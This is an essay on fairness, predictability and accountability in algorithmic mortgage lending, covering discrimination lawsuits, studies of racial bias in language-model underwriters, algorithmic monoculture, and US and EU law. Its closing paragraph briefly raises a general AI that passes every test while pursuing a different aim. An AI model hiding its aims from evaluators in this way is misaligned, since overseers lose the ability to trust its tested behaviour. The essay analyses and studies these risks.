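Lack of access does not seem to have been the borrowers' main problem. The two sides had reviewed more than 160,000 documents and questioned 42 witnesses, according to National Mortgage News' *Judge nixes class action bid in Wells Fargo redlining case*. With applicants' data and a scorecard this simple, an expert could remove one suspected proxy at a time, recalculate the scores and count how many black and white applicants would move to a different risk class. This would show whether the scorecard contributed to the gap, but not what the human underwriters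 did with the scores.

The borrowers' choice of whom to include also made their case harder. They had limited most of their claims for damages to minority applicants whom Wells Fargo rejected after an automated system had approved them. That system often came from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the two large companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Its approval was a clever substitute for the chapter's panel of judges because it gave an outside opinion on who was qualified. But the group also included people whom the bank's own score had approved, and it is hard to blame the score for their rejection.

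The ruling did not decide whether Wells Fargo discriminated. Donato left open the bank's request for a judgment without a trial, and said any trial would deal with the borrowers' claims individually. Dennis Ellis, the borrowers' lawyer, told National Mortgage News that the decision was procedural and that his team was considering what to do next. No later ruling seems to have received coverage. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still lists the case as ongoing. As of June 2026, Law360's running list of news about the case, *In re Wells Fargo Mortgage Discrimination Litigation*, had nothing after August 6, 2025.

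A different Wells Fargo case did end in a settlement, though it did not resolve the rejected borrowers' claims. Shareholders had accused the bank's officers and directors of mismanagement over discriminatory hiring and lending. The deal includes $100 million in mortgage assistance for low- and moderate-income borrowers, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Wells Fargo $110 Million Investor Deal Gets First Court Nod* (2026). The judge later gave it final approval, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo settles lawsuit alleging hiring, lending discrimination*.

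A newer case may get closer to the algorithm. Nine borrowers sued Navy Federal Credit Union after CNN reported racial gaps in its mortgage approvals. They blame what the ABA Banking Journal (2026) calls a "semi-automated underwriting algorithm". On February 9, 2026, a federal appeals court agreed with the trial judge that the borrowers could not seek damages as a class, but held that the trial court had been too quick to stop them from seeking a court order as a class (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, 2026). The case was to return to the trial court, where the two sides would exchange evidence on whether the algorithm discriminates (CU Times, *Virginia's Fourth Circuit Judges Split Ruling in Navy Federal's Discrimination Case*, 2026). Navy Federal then got an extension until June 9 to seek further review (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Navy Federal Credit Union, Applicant v. Laquita Oliver, et al*,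 2026).

### Language models as underwriters

Unlike plaintiffs, researchers can download a model, submit as many applications as they like and examine its internal workings. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, did this with Google's language model Gemma 3. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, county, loan amount and ratio of loan to home value, but one had a name associated with white people and the other a name associated with black people. The model could only approve or deny each application.

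The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with black-associated names. The two decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 in favor of the white-associated name and 10 in favor of the black-associated one. With so few disagreements, a true gap of more than about three-quarters of a percentage point would be hard to reconcile with the results. Many of the applications would probably have been rejected under any name, since the researchers drew incomes and loan amounts at random. But they also found no meaningful difference in how strongly the model leaned toward approval, or within bands of credit score.

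The model's internal processing was less reassuring. Gemma 3 processes an application in 48 layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. For every layer, Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the numbers for the white-associated application from those for its twin, then averaged the differences over all the pairs. The average grew through the layers but almost disappeared in the last one.

They then took 100 pairs, added multiples of the difference to the model's numbers, and checked whether its decisions changed. Adding large enough multiples in the middle layers turned nearly all of the 32 approvals for white-associated names into denials. Changing the numbers in the opposite direction, or starting from denials, had little effect. In another model, Qwen2.5, the technique worked mainly on applications with black-associated names, and in Llama 3.1 it mostly produced incoherent output.

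These interventions were much stronger than anything an ordinary application would produce. In the middle of Gemma 3, the average difference was only about 1% of the size of the model's internal numbers, and the researchers multiplied it by up to 40, so the change they added was up to about 40% of the size of those numbers. The applications in the paired test also included names, which hardly affected the model's decisions. A human loan officer who notices an applicant's race discriminates only if it affects what she does.

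To test whether any difference between names would have the same effect, the researchers repeated the experiment with pairs of names from the same racial group. The effect was much weaker, but the differences between those names were also much smaller, so multiplying them by the same amount gave a weaker push. A random push of equal strength would have been a better comparison. Only one of the four kinds of push had much effect in Gemma 3, which is better evidence that the signal has something to do with race and approval. This suggests that the model contains information it could use to discriminate, which is a good reason to repeat the paired test whenever somebody changes the model.

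Tripathy and Buckmann also used a sparse autoencoder, a standard tool that tries to separate a model's internal numbers into features people can recognize. They found no feature for race. The information may be spread over many features, or the tool may have been too coarse to detect it. An auditor who relied on this tool alone could have wrongly concluded that the model did not represent race. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's pessimism about neural networks holds up fairly well here, because the researchers could detect the signal for race and use it to change decisions, but could not explain how the model normally keeps it from affecting the outcome.

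In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (revised August 2025), Donald Bowen and colleagues tested language models from outside by taking real loan applications and varying the applicant's race and credit score. Models from three companies recommended more denials and higher interest rates for black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, and the gaps were largest for people with low credit scores and for riskier loans. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals but only reduced the gap in interest rates.

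The two experiments used different models and loan applications, so both results can be right. But with the added instruction, an auditor who only asked the models to approve or deny applications, as Tripathy and Buckmann did, would have found nothing wrong, even though black applicants were still getting higher interest rates. Since one added instruction made that much difference, an auditor also has to test the model with the exact instructions the lender uses.

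## Predictability, manipulation and responsibility

In the experiment by Bowen and colleagues, one added instruction changed how language models treated black borrowers, a change no borrower could have foreseen. Bostrom and Yudkowsky want algorithms that take over social functions to be predictable to the people they govern. They argue by analogy with *stare decisis*, the rule that courts follow precedent. An engineer may find the rule perverse, since it binds courts to past decisions even when better options are available. But people can write contracts sensibly only if they know how a court will enforce them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think the law's job is to "provide a predictable environment within which citizens can optimize their own lives".

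The same reasoning applies to mortgages. A couple who spend four years saving for a deposit and paying off their credit cards are counting on lenders still caring about those things when they apply. If the bank retrains its model every month, their effort may not help their application at all.

A predictable system need not be transparent. Suppose a loan officer has applied the same standard for thirty years but never explains it. People in town have seen who gets loans and can guess what he will do. A transparent system can also be unpredictable. If a bank gives out loans by lottery and publishes the odds and the code, everybody understands how it decides, but no applicant knows whether she will get a loan.

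They can guess only because they see his decisions. Courts publish their rulings, usually with reasons, while a national bank's decisions are private. So even a model that never changed would be unpredictable to most applicants unless the bank told them something about it.

A predictable rule can be unjust. The bank in the worked example rejects everyone who has lived in the poor district, and its decisions are easy to foresee once people know this. Fixed rules also preserve old errors. If that bank had to follow its own precedents, it could not switch to asking about steady work. Courts have the same problem and sometimes overrule themselves, as the US Supreme Court did in 1954 when it rejected school segregation. These are good objections to making predictability the only goal, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky list it as one criterion among several. A bank could meet much of the need for predictability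 by announcing changes to its rules well in advance.

### Same facts, different decisions

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested how far wording alone can change an algorithm's decision, using consumers' complaints about financial companies rather than loan applications. Priest had two language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, each rewrite 1,000 complaints in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, education, social class and location, and told them to keep every fact. Each model then decided, for every version it had written, whether the consumer should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

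GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 6.3% of the time. These rates are low partly because the models rarely awarded money. GPT-4o-mini awarded it for only 8.6% of the texts, so when at least one of two versions won money, the other got none about 36% of the time. For GPT-5-mini, the figure is about 43%.

An ordinary fairness audit would have found little wrong. Older, better-educated and richer-sounding writers did slightly better, but no gap in monetary awards was larger than half a percentage point. Rewriting the complaints in one plain style removed most of GPT-4o-mini's gaps by education and class, but did not make individual decisions clearly more stable. A lender would therefore have to test for predictability separately from fairness.

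Some of the rewrites changed a fact. Two other language models checked a sample, and one flagged 3.3% of the rewrites and the other 11.7%. Excluding the flagged rewrites only reduced GPT-4o-mini's disagreements in that sample from 5.0% to 4.7%. These rates would not apply directly to mortgages, because a loan file is mostly numbers. The risk is greater if a language model also reads text such as a borrower's letter explaining a missed payment.

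### Manipulation and recourse

A bank could make itself more predictable by publishing its rule, but this would also help people who want to cheat. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example of manipulation is a machine that scans airline luggage for weapons. Somebody might discover a shape that stops the machine from recognizing a pistol next to it. An airport can keep its methods secret without wronging anyone, because honest travelers don't need to know them. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a bank's rule, because honest borrowers need to know how to get a loan.

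Suppose the bank looks at how much applicants have in savings. One applicant saves for two years, and another borrows the money from her brother for a week. Both get a better score, but only the first has become a better borrower. The bank could avoid this problem by using only facts that applicants can't change, such as birthplace, but then a rejected applicant could do nothing to improve her chances.

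Research on strategic classification, named after a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, studies how to set a rule when people will respond to it. One approach is to allow for gaming in advance. If most applicants can borrow $2,000 for a week, a bank that wants $10,000 in real savings can ask for $12,000. But an honest applicant with $11,000 then has to borrow too in order to qualify.

Another approach is to reward real improvement more than gaming. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) describe a model in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* in which gaming raises one score a lot, while real improvement raises every score a little. Suppose gaming adds 10 points to one score, and the same effort spent on real improvement adds 4 points to each. If the bank uses one score, gaming helps the applicant more. If it averages five scores, gaming raises the average by only 2 points, while improvement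 raises it by 4. Five lenders with one score each would not work as well, because a borrower needs only one mortgage and can pick one lender to fool.

A bank can also help honest applicants without publishing its whole rule by offering recourse, which means telling a rejected applicant what she could change to get approved. For example, it could tell her that paying off $3,000 of her card debt would be enough. Citing her birthplace would not be recourse, because she can't change it. Cheats learn less from this advice than from the full rule, although enough applicants comparing notes could work out much of the rule. Following the advice should also make her more likely to repay. The advice is useful only if the bank still applies the same rule when she reapplies, so recourse depends on predictability.

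### When every lender says no

Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an applicant whom no bank in the world will approve, for reasons nobody can discover. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, have since argued that being rejected everywhere matters more than they expect most people to think, and that the lack of a known reason matters less. In their view, one lender with a silly rule does not wrong the people it rejects, so long as the rule isn't objectionable for another reason such as race, because lenders have no duty to pursue their own profits competently. But if many lenders use the same rule, the people it rejects lose access to an important part of life. Such a serious harm needs a justification, which a silly rule lacks, and even a profitable rule may not have a good enough one.

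Hedden and Raghavan reply that, with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up unemployed whether or not employers share an algorithm. They concede that sharing could exclude more people if every firm hired anyone above a fixed score, but they see no reason to expect more jobs just because firms use different algorithms. This reply is weaker for mortgages, because a bank that finds another applicant above its standard will often be willing to make another loan.

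Suppose each of five lenders wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject only 1 good applicant in 100,000, compared with 1 in 10 if they share a model. But if each lender also wrongly approves 20% of applicants who would default, independent mistakes give such an applicant a 67% chance of getting a loan from at least one lender, instead of 20% with a shared model. Lenders would probably notice the extra defaults and become stricter, which would undo some of the benefit to good applicants.

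Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, worry instead that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse on average. In their model, two firms take turns hiring the best remaining candidate. If they share a ranking, the second firm must take the next candidate on it, but if they rank candidates separately, the second firm gets an independent assessment, which can be worth more than a modest gain in accuracy. Under fairly general conditions, both firms would rationally adopt some algorithm that is more accurate than their own judgment, even though they would hire better people without it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. Both results concern firms competing for scarce candidates, so they apply only loosely to banks,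 which can approve everyone who meets their standard.

The best real evidence also comes from hiring. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4 million job applications that one company, pymetrics, had used online games to screen for 156 employers. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected for all four, compared with about 3% if each position had rejected people independently at the average rate of 42%. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none.

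Some of these people may have been unsuited to the jobs, so the pattern does not prove that the algorithms kept making the same mistake. The researchers compared the pattern with an earlier experiment that used fictitious résumés, in which rejections by different employers looked independent. But the experimenters had designed those résumés to be about equally appealing, so there were no consistently weak applicants for employers to agree on rejecting.

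Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, and at least 52 of them accepted each applicant. So even with a single supplier, nobody in the sample was in quite the position of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's borrower. But an applicant had to try 25 models to get the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Creel and Hellman would have lenders choose at random among several equally accurate models, so that one model's mistakes don't lead every lender to reject the same person. This would make each lender's decision harder to predict, but a good applicant could be more confident of getting a loan from some lender.

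### Who answers for a refusal

Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask who takes the blame when an AI system fails. Bureaucrats already hide behind procedures that spread responsibility until nobody is at fault, and they may find it even easier to hide behind an impartial machine. Letting officials override the machine does not solve this, because an official will be blamed personally for a mistaken override but can blame the machine if she accepts its mistake. She may therefore accept a decision even when she suspects it is wrong.

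In lending, this incentive works mostly against applicants. If a loan officer overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the file shows that she approved the loan, but if she accepts the refusal, nobody will find out whether the applicant would have repaid. Turning down someone the algorithm approved is safe for the same reason. If the argument is right, officers are likely to be more willing to override approvals than refusals.

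Research on courts gives the argument some support. The economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where an algorithm gave judges explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations made judges more lenient in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendations protected judges from blame if a defendant they released committed a crime.

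But people do not always defer to machines. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had shown staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the families, which a loan officer looking only at a score would not have.

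Often no human has a chance to object. The positions that Bommasani and colleagues studied attracted an average of 2,404 applications each, and employers were unlikely to look at anyone the algorithm had not recommended. Human underwriters made the final decisions at Wells Fargo, but no human did at the online lender that Coots and colleagues audited.

A bank could change the incentive by lending to a small random sample of the applicants whom its algorithm narrowly rejects. If most of them repaid, the bank would know that such refusals were often mistakes, and an officer who never questioned them would be accountable for that.

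### What applicants can demand

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B entitle a rejected applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal, so a lender that could not give them would be breaking the law. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, "length of residence" can be an adequate reason, even though it does not tell her how long she would need to live at her address.

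European law gives people rights against decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the agency could have said that it only calculated a number, and the lender that it only used one, which is the kind of evasion that Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared.

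In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the court decided in 2025, a phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data were actually used, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must show them to a court or regulator, which decides how much to disclose. The court also suggested that it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result, which comes close to recourse.

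The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and adds duties for them, including managing risks, keeping records and arranging human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to December 2, 2027, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also lists as the start date. A system that a private lender already uses by then is exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

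Article 86 of the Act also entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk system played in a decision, according to the text in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. It is unclear whether applicants can already use this right, because the postponement doesn't mention Article 86 but covers the rules that define which systems are high-risk. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because EU data protection law already contains an equivalent right.

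### From loan approvers to general AI

Bostrom and Yudkowsky change their standard for general AI, meaning AI that can work across many domains as humans do. Their first example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have listed a good move for every position, and if they had given it their own moves, it would have played no better than they did. So the programmers gave up predicting individual moves, but they could still be confident that Deep Blue's moves would tend to lead to a win.

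A general AI would face situations that its designers had never imagined, so they could not check its behavior in each one. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the designers to an engineer who promises that his airplane is very safe but has no idea how it will fly, or even whether it will flap its wings. They admit that this promise sounds bad, but doubt that any other guarantee would be possible. The AI's specific behavior may be unpredictable "even if the programmers do everything right". People would instead have to verify what the system is trying to do, using a method that would not classify it as safe unless it was.

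If social requirements attach to the work, as the chapter's argument assumes, a general AI that took over mortgage lending would owe applicants the same predictability as a simpler loan approver. It would have to be trying to decide in ways that applicants could foresee. Kasparov could not foresee Deep Blue's moves, but he knew it would keep to the rules of chess. A human judge has general intelligence, and lawyers can often predict her rulings because she is trying to follow precedent. Verifying that an AI was trying to be predictable would be harder than submitting ten applications, because a system can do well in every case somebody thought to test and still be trying to do something else.
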